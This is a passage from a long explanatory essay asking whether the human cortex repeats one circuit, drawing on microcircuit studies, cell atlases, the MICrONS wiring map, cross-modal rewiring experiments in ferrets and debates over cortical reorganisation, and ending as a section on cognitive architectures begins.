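Comparisons between species don't show how long the instructions for a piece of cortex need to be. If the human cortex is one small circuit repeated many times, the construction plan could describe the circuit once, then specify how many copies to make and what to connect them to. If each of the cortex's nearly 200 areas has its own design, the plan has to be much longer.

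Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 1978 essay, *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*, that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. Two decades earlier, he had lowered electrodes straight down through the touch area of a cat's cortex and found that neurons lying above one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In the essay he proposed that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns of roughly a hundred neurons each, all built in much the same way. The function of each area would then depend on its connections. Visual cortex would be visual because its input comes from the eyes, and motor cortex would move the body because its output goes to the spinal cord.

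Cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas run much the same algorithm on different inputs, grew out of this essay. The word "algorithm" comes from the engineer Jeff Hawkins, who popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* notes that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar "processing" function.

Columns have turned out to be hard to define as the repeated unit. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes two of the problems: the cortex has no sharp boundaries between columns, and cells in the same column often respond to different things. Many researchers who favour repetition now speak instead of a canonical microcircuit, a pattern of connections between types of cell that can be described without specifying where one copy ends and the next begins.

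### The circuit, layer by layer

The idea took its modern form in work on the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge (1989), in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, put electrodes inside single neurons and sent a brief electrical pulse along the fibres that carry visual signals. All 53 neurons responded with a burst of excitation followed by 100 to 200 milliseconds of inhibition. But the inhibition peaked later in the upper layers, after about 110 milliseconds, than in the deep layers, after about 28.

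They then looked for the simplest circuit that would behave this way. A computer model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population could not produce both patterns. A model with upper pyramidal cells, deep pyramidal cells and inhibitory cells could, with one type of inhibition four times as strong on the deep cells. To test this model, they changed the strength of its inhibition and used drugs to make matching changes in real neurons. The model's responses closely matched those of the neurons.

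Douglas and Martin (2004), in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, set out the fuller wiring, building on a diagram that Charles Gilbert and Torsten Wiesel had drawn for the cat. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* gives a similar account of where each layer's output goes, and Mahon adds some details about the thalamus:

| Layer | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
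| 1 | Feedback from other cortical areas; some parts of the thalamus | Few cell bodies; the inputs reach the branches of cells lower down |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5; other cortical areas |
| 4 | Thalamus; layer 6 | Layers 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Layers 2 and 3 | Layer 6; structures below the cortex and, from motor cortex, the spinal cord |
| 6 | Layer 5; some input from the thalamus | Layer 4; back to the thalamus |

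The thalamus sends the cortex only a weak signal. It supplies just 4 per cent of the synapses in the main input layer of primary visual cortex, according to a figure cited in *A DCM study of spectral asymmetries in feedforward and feedback connections*. Most of the rest come from nearby cortical cells, which amplify the signal by exciting one another. If each round of mutual excitation returned 80 per cent of the activity that went into it, an input of 1 would grow to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5. If each round returned 110 per cent, the activity would grow without limit. Inhibitory cells prevent this, because the same activity excites them and they then damp the pyramidal cells. Douglas and colleagues concluded that excitation and inhibition are inseparable in the cortex, and that cortical processing cannot depend on the precise timing of single inputs, because the response lasts far longer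 than the delays between cells.

Douglas and Martin suggest that the circuit's upper-layer neurons together explore the possible interpretations of their input, then settle on one that fits the signals from the rest of the brain. They found the same basic pattern of excitatory connections in the auditory and motor cortex of primates and in the whisker area of rodents. They compare the differences between cats and monkeys to those between a grandfather clock and a Swiss chronometer. For example, primary visual cortex in macaques has eight subtypes of layer 6 pyramidal cell, which they regard as variations on two types found in other species.

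Most of the detail still came from the visual cortex. Douglas and Martin acknowledged that nobody had matched Gilbert and Wiesel's achievement anywhere else in the cortex. The 1989 test used an electrical pulse partly because researchers could repeat it in areas whose function they didn't know, but the paper reports results only for the visual cortex.

### Ten computations and a reply

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked whether the search for a single circuit was misguided. Nearly four decades after the proposal, they wrote, neuroscientists still disagreed about whether a canonical circuit exists, in anatomy or in function. They suggested that the cortex has a varied set of reusable building blocks, much as a microprocessor has a set of basic instructions. Their companion *Frequently Asked Questions* includes a table of ten computations that might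 be among these blocks, which they present as a preliminary guess.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to brain theory and AI safety, answered the table item by item. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, supposes that every part of the cortex builds small predictive models, tests them against its input and combines those that are compatible. A model of "purple" and a model of "jar" can make a model of a purple jar. Half of the table's entries show the pattern of the exchange:

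| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | Byrnes's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually after use |
| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia learn which cortical patterns precede reward and strengthen them |
| Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | All areas learn sequences; even vision needs them, to recognise a splash |
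| Gain control (scaling a response to the activity around it) | Many cortical areas | Part of the common algorithm |
| Variable binding (tying a value to a placeholder, such as a word to the role of subject) | Higher areas, perhaps with the basal ganglia | Models for "you", "noun" and "subject" join into a larger model |

Gain control and the routing of information could belong to the shared circuit, since Marcus and colleagues themselves place them in many areas. Working memory and variable binding are harder to explain with a shared circuit, and Byrnes only sketches answers. He did not build a program that does both, and he says he hadn't really looked into working memory. He later added a warning that he wrote the piece early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes.

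One of the original arguments against a repeated circuit is also weaker now. Marcus and colleagues observed in 2014 that uniform software such as deep learning had made little progress with reasoning or language. Large language models, which stack many near-identical layers, now handle both. Their success shows that a repeated structure can learn to handle grammar, though it doesn't show how the cortex does so.

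### Anatomy, computation and learning rule

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that cortical areas have the same anatomy, that they perform the same computation, and that they learn by the same rule.

AlphaZero's chess and Go networks have nearly the same layout and exactly the same learning rule, but after training they compute very different things. If cortical areas were like this, Marcus and colleagues would be right that prefrontal and visual cortex do different jobs, and Byrnes would be right that neither needs its own design.

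Similar anatomy doesn't guarantee a shared learning rule. Marcus and colleagues imagine two groups of layer 5 cells with the same shape and position, one using molecular tags to find particular partners and the other adjusting its connections according to activity. The forum post *How uniform is the neocortex?* raises the possibility that cortical tissue is like stem cells. Each patch might start out flexible and then follow a different inherited programme depending on the kind of input it detects. Such a cortex would look uniform and adapt well to new inputs, but it would need a long inherited plan to specify those programmes.

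Conversely, areas with visibly different anatomy may still learn in the same way, as an LSTM and a transformer can. Byrnes expects cell densities and other settings to vary from area to area, and the genome to specify a rough wiring diagram between areas. He thinks visual cortex could control movement with the right connections, though not quite as well as motor cortex does.

### What the cell atlases found

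Since 2023 biologists have been able to check the anatomical claim in far more detail by measuring which genes are active in millions of single cells. Software then groups cells with similar gene activity into types. The number of types depends on how finely researchers divide the groups, so totals for different species are not directly comparable.

*A High-Resolution Transcriptomic and Spatial Atlas of Cell Types in the Whole Mouse Brain* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters within 338 broader subclasses. *Transcriptomic Diversity of Cell Types across the Adult Human Brain* (Siletti, Hodge and colleagues, 2023) sorts more than 3 million cell nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters, and divides those into 3,313 subclusters.

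Whether the cortex is uniform depends on how much its areas differ from one another. Most of this variety doesn't bear on that, because it lies outside the cortex or between its layers. In *Transcriptomic Cytoarchitecture Reveals Principles of Human Neocortex Organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) sampled eight areas of the human cortex, including visual, motor and association areas. They found the same 24 cell subclasses in all eight, but the proportions of the excitatory subclasses varied a great deal.

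Cortical areas look less uniform when their cells are divided into finer types. In *Shared and Distinct Transcriptomic Cell Types across Neocortical Areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) compared a visual and a motor area of the mouse and distinguished 133 cell types, including 61 inhibitory and 56 excitatory ones. Nearly all the inhibitory types appeared in both areas, but most of the excitatory types appeared in only one. These two areas lie far apart, however, and later sampling of the whole mouse cortex found that cell types often change gradually from one area to the next. When birds are compared with mammals, inhibitory cells also match much better than excitatory cells.

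So the areas of the cortex share the same subclasses of cells, but their excitatory neurons differ in many fine details. The atlases can't show whether these differences matter for computation. They also describe adult brains, in which some of the differences could result from an area's connections and experience.

Visual and motor cortex depart from the standard pattern in opposite directions. Human primary visual cortex has an enlarged layer 4, a different balance of excitatory to inhibitory neurons, and some specialised inhibitory types. Motor cortex has so little layer 4 that anatomists long described it as missing. Its strongest local connections run downwards, from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas sensory areas have prominent upward connections from layer 4. But Yamawaki, Borges and colleagues (2014), in *A Genuine Layer 4 in Motor Cortex with Prototypical Synaptic Circuit Connectivity*,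 found cells in mouse motor cortex that receive signals from the thalamus and pass them up to layers 2 and 3. Layer 4 there seems to be reduced and hard to see rather than absent, which is a smaller departure from the standard pattern.

Prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, looks more distinctive. Marcus and colleagues cite evidence that its pyramidal cells have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals, as those in primary visual areas. Its neurons connect to one another more densely, and some of its synapses briefly strengthen with repeated use, whereas most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken. These features might support working memory by helping activity persist. *The connections of neocortical pyramidal cells can implement the learning of new categories* (Rolls, 2021) describes the differences between areas as quantitative rather than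 qualitative. Quantitative differences add little to the plan's length, since changing the number of spines takes fewer bits than specifying a new circuit. But they can still change what a circuit does. In the amplifying loop above, raising the return from 80 per cent to 95 per cent raises the total from 5 to 20 and makes activity last much longer.

### The MICrONS wiring map

Cell types show which parts are present but not how they connect. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (Barsotti, Correia and Cardona, 2021) notes that the original circuit diagrams relied on sparse samples of neurons. It sees enormous support for the canonical microcircuit in the similarities between cortical areas, but also differences that only complete wiring maps from several areas could clarify.

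The MICrONS project, whose main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, produced the largest such map of a mammal's cortex so far. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then cut that tissue into almost 28,000 slices, photographed the slices with electron microscopes, and used software to trace the cells from slice to slice. The reconstruction includes more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses.

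One of the project's papers, *Inhibitory Specificity from a Connectomic Census of Mouse Visual Cortex*, reports that many inhibitory neurons target particular types of excitatory cell, or particular parts of those cells, rather than inhibiting every cell nearby. The single inhibitory population described in 1989 was therefore a large simplification, and the true circuit takes longer to describe.

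*Functional Connectomics Reveals General Wiring Rule in Mouse Visual Cortex* also supports uniformity. Ding, Fahey and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between layers and visual areas. Artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task developed the same tendency. The wiring pattern could therefore come from learning, in which case the genome would not need to specify it.

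MICrONS is a very detailed map, but it covers only the visual areas of one mouse's cortex. Researchers would need a similar map of motor or prefrontal cortex to test whether the circuit repeats.

### One rule for cortical learning

Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, argues that the same learning rule operates throughout the cortex. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he sets three requirements for a theory of cortical learning. The theory must approximate a method known to produce powerful intelligence, run on known brain circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He argues that only one current theory meets all three, a conclusion he calls deliberately provocative.

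The method is error backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which works out how much each connection contributed to a mistake. Many neuroscientists have doubted that brains could do this, because it seems to need separate pathways to carry error signals backwards. In O'Reilly's theory the same neurons carry a prediction and then the outcome, and the error is the difference between the two moments:

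error ≈ activity when the outcome arrives − activity during the prediction

Layers 5 and 6 supply the two signals through their connections to the thalamus. Many fairly weak fibres from layer 6 set up a prediction there. Then a few very strong fibres from layer 5 of a lower area fire in bursts, imposing the actual outcome. The thalamus sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, and the change between them spreads through the two-way connections between areas. In an earlier model, *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), outcomes arrived about every 100 milliseconds. The 2026 version allows about 200 milliseconds for a complete cycle. O'Reilly describes equivalent connections for the back and the front of the cortex, so the scheme could in principle apply to all of it.

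Each synapse must also detect whether activity is rising or falling. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete, one tracking recent activity and the other averaging over a longer period. In a simplified version, the first reflects only the last 100 milliseconds and the second the whole 200. An experiment by Jang and colleagues drove pairs of connected neurons at different rates in each half of this period and repeated the pattern ten times:

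| Firing rate in first and second half | Recent rate minus average | Measured effect on synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 per second | 50 − 37.5 = +12.5 | Stronger |
| 50, then 25 per second | 25 − 37.5 = −12.5 | Weaker |
| 25 throughout | 0 | No net change |
| 50 throughout | 0 | No net change |

The last row is the most informative. In Hebbian learning, the traditional account, synapses strengthen when the cells they connect are active together, so the pairs that fired fastest throughout should have strengthened most.

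This is good evidence that synapses can respond to change over time, but it is far from establishing the whole theory. The experiment used a standard laboratory preparation, so it doesn't show that intact brains propagate errors from layer to layer, or that prefrontal synapses follow the same rule as visual ones. The different speeds of the two enzymes remain a hypothesis. The theory also depends heavily on the first requirement. AI's success with backpropagation shows that it is sufficient for powerful learning, but evolution may have found another method that engineers have not.

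O'Reilly describes a second, faster kind of learning. In the hippocampus, and apparently in the layer 5 output cells of the cortex, strong signals to a cell's outermost branches can quickly change its other synapses, even when the relevant inputs came seconds apart. He suggests that this lets output cells adjust rapidly to what slower learning has built up. So even on his account, the cortex probably uses more than one learning rule, though two or three would still be few.

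### Beyond the cortex

Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the brain as a whole would not be. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) discusses several structures outside the cortex whose wiring seems to suit different problems.

Signals pass through the cerebellum largely in one direction, whereas the cortex is full of loops. The cerebellum uses errors in movement to keep its model of the body up to date, and damage to it leaves people unable to adapt when their body changes. The basal ganglia suppress many possible actions and release one at a time, learning from reward which to choose. Their main circuits already existed in our common ancestor with the lamprey more than 500 million years ago, so they are older than the cortex. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that the cortex may have evolved as a flexible resource for the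 basal ganglia to train. The hippocampus can store an event after a single experience and may replay it later, giving the cortex, which learns more slowly, many chances to learn from it.

The hypothalamus is a small cluster of many distinct groups of cells that regulate hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and sexual behaviour. In the mouse atlas, the lower parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and much of the brainstem, contain many more types of neuron than the upper parts do. Siletti and colleagues also found great diversity in the human midbrain and hindbrain. Cell variety is therefore greatest in regions that regulate the body and its drives, and comparatively modest in the large cortex. The number of cell types doesn't directly measure how many genetic instructions a region needs, but this pattern is roughly what we would expect if many specific circuits evolved in the old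 parts of the brain while the cortex relied on learning.

### A general learner with inborn teachers

Marblestone and colleagues develop this into a position between Turing's and Minsky's. They propose that the brain contains powerful, general learning machinery, and that evolution controls what it learns through many inborn cost functions, which are measures of error that learning reduces. AlphaZero uses a single formula for this. They suggest that different areas of the brain have different cost functions, which also change as a child develops.

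Hands, for example, matter to infants because they show what people do, but a learner that only looks for patterns in images has little reason to single them out. Shimon Ullman and colleagues gave a computer program a simple inborn rule to look for things that move other things. These "mover" events often involve hands, so the rule gives the program probable examples from which it can learn to recognise hands by appearance. A second rule, that people tend to look towards hands, helps it learn to follow a person's gaze.

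The crude rule thus trains a recogniser that can do more than the rule can. Marblestone and colleagues argue that it may be much easier for evolution to specify such a rule than the finished skill. Newborn babies are attracted to two dark dots above a line, and this attraction could help train them to recognise faces in the same way. Young indigo buntings memorise the constellations before they leave the nest and later use them to migrate, so their plan has to include an instruction to study the night sky but not a map of it.

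On this proposal, all areas may share a learning rule while their cost functions and inputs vary. In the usual form of cortical uniformity, every area reduces the same kind of error and only the inputs vary. Marblestone and colleagues point out that their version has an advantage for evolution, because an improvement to the shared rule would help the whole cortex, while a change to one area's cost function could improve that area alone. However, they expect several kinds of learning and many specialised structures, and compare the result to Minsky's Society of Mind. Marblestone had co-written the critique of the canonical circuit two years earlier, and the two papers are compatible.

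In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, learns its content from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest and steer this learning with inborn signals such as pain, hunger and the appeal of company. Byrnes gives the cortex a simpler design than Marblestone and colleagues do, and places most of the inherited detail in those two regions.

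The clearest evidence that brains can work this way comes from flies. Marblestone and colleagues describe twenty types of dopamine neuron that send signals to the mushroom body, a structure that learns about smells. Each type signals to particular compartments and trains them separately. Some of the wiring in the fly's smell system is genetically fixed, some is effectively random and some is learned. Nobody has traced a comparable set of teaching signals through a mammal's cortex. When two cortical areas differ, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a different cost function or only different input.

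If the intermediate position is right, a short learning rule could be part of a much longer plan. Suppose the rule fits into Nielsen's thousand lines of code, or about 40 kilobytes, and the brain has 1,000 inborn signals. If each signal takes 2.5 kilobytes, about the size of Shuvaev and colleagues' smallest genome for recognising digits, all 1,000 need 2.5 megabytes. That is about 60 times as long as the learning rule but only 4 per cent of the 64 megabytes of functional DNA. The number of signals is invented, and the real total could be several times larger or smaller.

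It is also unclear how many of these signals are necessary for intelligence. Thirst motivates an animal, but a mind without it could presumably still learn mathematics. An inborn interest in hands, faces and voices may be harder to omit, because it leads a child towards the people it learns almost everything else from. Marblestone and colleagues doubt that any generic learner, however powerful, would learn what humans need to know in the order they need it. But a learner with far more data than a child might manage without such guidance, and its plan could then leave out many of the signals that a human brain requires.

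## What rewiring, blindness and injury show

Anatomy can show that two areas of adult cortex differ, but not whether one could have learned the other's job. To test that, researchers have to change the input an area receives and see what it learns to do. If auditory cortex can learn to process signals from the eyes, the brain's construction plan may not need separate designs for seeing and hearing. If it can't, or if it still organizes those signals as it would sounds, auditory cortex probably has a design of its own.

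### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, which published two papers on them in *Nature* in April 2000. The laboratory used ferrets because their brains are very immature at birth, and fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex. One day after birth, the researchers cut off sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. They also destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to auditory cortex by its usual route. The surgery did not touch the cortex or its connections with the thalamus. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, a review of such experiments, describes similar operations on newborn hamsters,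 including some that caused retinal fibres to grow into the part of the thalamus that processes touch.

The inner ear sorts sounds by frequency along a line, so auditory cortex normally has a one-dimensional map running from low notes to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990) reports a two-dimensional map of the retina there instead.

The first of the 2000 papers, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000), looked for a more elaborate feature of visual cortex. Many neurons there respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. At certain points, called pinwheel centres, patches for all the angles meet like the vanes of a toy windmill. Sharma and colleagues studied 17 adult ferrets, six of which had undergone the surgery.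 They showed the animals striped patterns at different angles and filmed the surface of the brain, which reflects light slightly differently where neurons are active. They also injected a tracer that travels along nerve fibres, to see which cells were connected to the injected spot.

| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | no response to the stripes | 1.1 | 4.5 |
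| Patches of connected cells around one injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Length of the region containing those cells | 3.2 mm | 4.0 mm | 4.8 mm |

The rewired cortex had developed an orientation map, but it was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex. Its patches were larger and less regularly spaced, and its pinwheel centres were only a quarter as dense. However, recordings from 42 cells in rewired auditory cortex and 48 in normal visual cortex showed no difference in how sharply individual neurons preferred one angle. In both areas, long-range connections mostly joined patches that preferred similar angles.

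A ferret's auditory cortex can build a rough orientation map from visual signals, so the genome need not contain a plan for the map that works only in visual cortex. Visual cortex might still have extra instructions that make its map neater, and Sharma and colleagues take the differences between the two maps as a sign of limits on what activity can shape.

Later work in the same laboratory found some of these limits. Ellsworth (2004), in *Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity*, rewired mice and found that the auditory thalamus kept its own pattern of gene activity even when its signals came from the eyes. The auditory thalamus also has a chemical gradient, much like one in the visual thalamus, that helps arriving fibres spread out in an orderly way. In mice without the genes for this gradient, the retinal fibres scattered more widely. So some of the order in a rewired animal's visual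 map probably comes from inherited chemistry that the two pathways share.

Ellsworth also tested how quickly mice learned to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. Normal mice learn this faster for a sound than for a light, perhaps because the auditory thalamus connects directly to the amygdala. The rewired mice learned to fear a light faster than normal mice did, because signals from their eyes entered a pathway whose outgoing connections were still auditory.

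### Whether the ferrets could see

In 1890 the psychologist William James predicted that if surgeons could swap the nerves of the eye and the ear, we would hear the lightning and see the thunder. The second *Nature* paper tested something close to this. *Rewired animals and sensory substitution* (O'Regan, 2013) describes how Sur's group rewired only one hemisphere of each ferret and trained the animals using lights and sounds that only the normal hemisphere would process. The ferrets learned to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound.

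The researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets went to the side for lights. They should have gone to the side for sounds if they always interpreted activity in auditory cortex as sound.

The rewired hemisphere also kept some of its ordinary visual pathway, so the signals might have reached visual cortex by that route. To rule this out, the team destroyed the visual thalamus on that side, and the ferrets still responded correctly. The team then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, and the animals could no longer respond to lights on that side, although they still responded to sounds. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critique of the wider field, Makin and Krakauer (2023) call this last step the most striking.

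A further test measured how sharp this vision was. The ferrets could tell coarse stripes from finer ones using the rewired pathway, but they needed wider stripes than animals using the normal one, so O'Regan's description of rewired animals as almost as efficient as normal ones at visual tasks seems too generous. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur says that the environment does not "write on a blank slate". According to Pallas Lab, the website of one of the researchers, later experiments found that visual input impaired what hearing remained in the rewired cortex.

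### Visual cortex in blind people

In people born blind, the visual cortex never receives its usual input. Hurley and Noë's *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* reviews brain activity scans of people who were born blind or lost their sight early. Their visual cortex became more active when they read Braille or did other tasks by touch, whereas in sighted people it became less active during touch.

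To test whether the visual cortex was helping or merely active, other researchers disrupted it with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the skull to interfere briefly with the tissue below. When the pulses targeted visual cortex, early-blind readers made more mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots and dots that made no sense. The same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people. Makin and Krakauer cite a study in which pulses to the visual cortex doubled the number of Braille errors, compared with pulses aimed into the air.

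O'Regan describes another experiment in which early-blind people learned to use a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on the tongue. After training, TMS over their visual cortex made some of them feel tingling on the tongue.

These results suggest that visual cortex can take on work for touch, but Makin and Krakauer doubt this for three reasons. Disrupting visual cortex harmed Braille reading more than disrupting the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if visual cortex only assisted with touch. TMS over visual cortex also makes it harder for blind people to process the meanings of words, so the Braille errors may not come from touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other brain areas, so it is hard to tell which area caused the errors.

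If visual cortex helps blind people with language, that would be stronger evidence for a general learner than if it helps them with touch, because language is much less like vision. Several studies have reported activity in blind people's visual cortex during language, arithmetic and memory tasks. But Makin and Krakauer argue that these tasks differ in too many ways to show what visual cortex is doing.

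### Growing up with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, yet children who lose it can still learn to talk, because the matching areas on the right take over. Adults whose left hemisphere is damaged by a stroke show a similar shift, but they recover much less. Vision and movement transfer less well than language. People with one hemisphere lose sight in half of their visual field and usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body.

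Half a brain can support conversation, which is impressive, but the right hemisphere may not have to learn an unfamiliar function to do it. The two hemispheres are near mirror images, and a plan could build tissue suited to language on both sides. Makin and Krakauer support this view with scans of a person born without a left temporal lobe. In this person, language activated areas on the right that are also active, though less strongly, in people with complete brains. Damage to the right hemisphere around birth can also hold back language, so the right hemisphere normally contributes to it.

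Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong problems with movement, thinking or behaviour, even though the brain should be at its most adaptable then. This counts against the idea that any healthy piece of cortex can replace any other. But it doesn't show that the surviving cortex is unable to learn, because a large stroke also destroys the fibres that would carry signals to and from it.

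### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortical reorganisation does not exist, even in infancy. To count as reorganised, they say, an area must receive a new kind of input and perform a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and both changes must matter for behaviour. They argue that in the famous cases the brain strengthens connections and abilities it already had.

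In mice, each whisker has its own small patch of touch cortex, but some cells in each patch also respond to neighbouring whiskers. Researchers destroyed the patch for one whisker and then plucked all the others, so that the mouse had to depend on the whisker whose patch was gone. Cells in nearby patches that already responded to that whisker began to respond more strongly. No additional cells began responding to it, so the apparent takeover of nearby patches was a strengthening of existing responses.

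Something similar may happen in blindness. In the visual cortex of blind people, most of the activity for touch and sound occurs in higher areas, several of which respond to more than one sense in sighted people too. For example, when sighted volunteers learned Braille, reading it activated an area that normally handles printed words. Another area responds to the sight of bodies. In people born blind, it responds to the shapes of hands that they explore by touch, so it still seems to deal with bodies even though the information comes from touch instead of sight.

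Whether deaf cats' brains have reorganised depends on how reorganisation is defined. In one study, three deaf cats were better than three hearing cats at detecting movement and at locating things at the edge of their vision, but no better on other visual tests. Cooling particular auditory areas to switch them off removed these advantages. In a second study, switching off an auditory area that normally locates sounds left three early-deafened cats almost unable to locate objects by sight on the opposite side, but did not affect the sight of hearing cats. Most people would say the area had taken on a new role in the deaf cats, but Makin and Krakauer do not count this as reorganisation because the area still locates things. They also point out that switching off primary auditory cortex had no effect on the cats' vision, and that switching off a visual area blinded both deaf and hearing cats.

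Some children born with dense cataracts could see to some extent straight after surgery, even at the age of 12, which suggests that other senses had not completely taken over their visual cortex. They were also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines like railway tracks distort the apparent length of two bars. Cataracts let some light through, which may have kept the visual system working. But early blindness can have lasting effects. AudiologyOnline's *Brief Postnatal Blindness Triggers Long-Lasting Reorganization in the Brain* reports that visual cortex still responded to sound in people whose sight was restored before their first birthday.

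Amputation was another standard example. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm as well. Hurley and Noë give the usual explanation, that signals from the face spread into the neighbouring arm area of the cortex. In 2025, a team including Makin published scans of a small number of people before and after an arm amputation, and found that their body maps remained stable. This design is better than comparing amputees with other people, because each person's earlier scan shows what their own map was like. But these were adults whose maps had formed over decades of normal use, so the result is weak evidence about how flexible the maps are in infancy.

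The rewired ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer. They accept that the auditory cortex received a new input and developed new responses, but object that the animals only had to detect a light, which doesn't require an orientation map. They overlook the test with coarse and fine stripes, which required more than detection, although it still didn't show that the ferrets used the map.

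Makin and Krakauer propose instead that primary auditory and visual cortex perform similar operations on whatever input they get, as Sur's group had already suggested. This is a limited form of cortical uniformity, so the critique of reorganisation partly supports the idea of a shared design. Makin and Krakauer think the result might have been different if the visual signals had gone to prefrontal cortex, which is built less like a primary sensory area. Nobody has tried this, so the ferret experiments support a shared design for the senses much better than a shared design for the whole cortex.

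### Learned skills in fixed places

Small injuries can remove one ability and leave others nearly intact. According to lecture slides from the University at Buffalo, damage to the underside of the visual system can take away colour vision or cause prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces. The areas involved are also in roughly the same place in most people. Both facts seem to support the idea that each ability depends on a module that evolved for it.

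But a learned skill has to be stored somewhere, and damage to that place will destroy it. A small brain injury can take away an adult's ability to read while leaving speech intact, even though writing is too recent for a reading module to have evolved. A narrow deficit therefore can't by itself show that a skill is inborn.

Learned skills settle in the same places in different people, which is more puzzling. If engineers train the same neural network twice from different random weights, a particular skill usually ends up in different units each time. A cortex that was the same everywhere and connected at random would presumably behave like this, so one person's face area could be where another's language area is.

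Connections in the cortex follow a regular pattern. Fibres from the eyes reach the back of the brain in everyone, and each area has typical connections with others. An area that receives detailed signals from the centre of the visual field is well placed to learn about faces, because people usually look straight at them. The body area could still specialise in bodies in blind people for a similar reason, if its connections with areas for touch and movement develop without sight.

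A plan for these connections could be quite short. For 200 cortical areas, a table showing which areas send fibres to which others has 200 × 199 = 39,800 entries. At one bit each, that is about 5 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the 64 megabytes of functional DNA. The instructions that guide growing fibres to their targets would add to this, but they would not have to describe what a face looks like.

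Face blindness from birth is harder to explain this way. Some people with good eyesight never learn to recognise faces normally, although a general learner ought to be able to use another piece of cortex. Perhaps no other piece gets suitable signals, or perhaps these people lack the inborn attraction to faces that normally guides the learning. Recognising faces may also need a specialised circuit. Knowing which part of the brain normally recognises faces doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

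### Why the substitute is worse

The brain seems to be most flexible early in life. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. Nearly all the neurons they tested in the kittens' visual cortex then responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. Most of these neurons normally respond to both eyes, so Makin and Krakauer again attribute the change to existing connections growing stronger or weaker, but they agree that young brains change more.

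Even at the best age, the substitute tissue does not match the original. Sur told Reuters in 2000 that other areas could take over from lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (reprinted in Bioprocess Online, 2000).

The ferrets' poorer eyesight may mean that visual cortex has a special design for seeing, but it could also be due to the worse signals that auditory cortex received. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the input to auditory cortex seems to have come from retinal cells called W cells, whereas visual cortex gets its input from X and Y cells. X cells carry much of the fine detail in normal vision, so an animal might see less sharply without their input, whichever part of the cortex processed the signals. To measure how much of the difference comes from the cortex itself, researchers would have to give auditory cortex the same signals that visual cortex receives.

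## What hand-built cognitive architectures showed

Another way to find out what a mind needs is to try to build one. Since the 1950s, researchers have written programs meant to cover thinking as a whole instead of one skill such as chess. Each has a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories, processes and learning mechanisms that stays the same for every task. Uniform architectures have a few very general mechanisms, and diverse architectures have many specialised ones. Their history is therefore a long but uncontrolled experiment on simple and complex minds, because the programs differed in their tasks, funding and computers as well as in their design.

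Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare a cognitive architecture to a building's foundation, roof and rooms, and knowledge to its furniture. One designer may build in an ability that another leaves to knowledge, just as some buildings have built-in shelves and others rely on bookcases. In most of these programs, people also supplied the knowledge. Whatever programmers put in before learning starts belongs to the construction plan, so a program with a very simple architecture can still have a very long plan.

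### One search method for every problem

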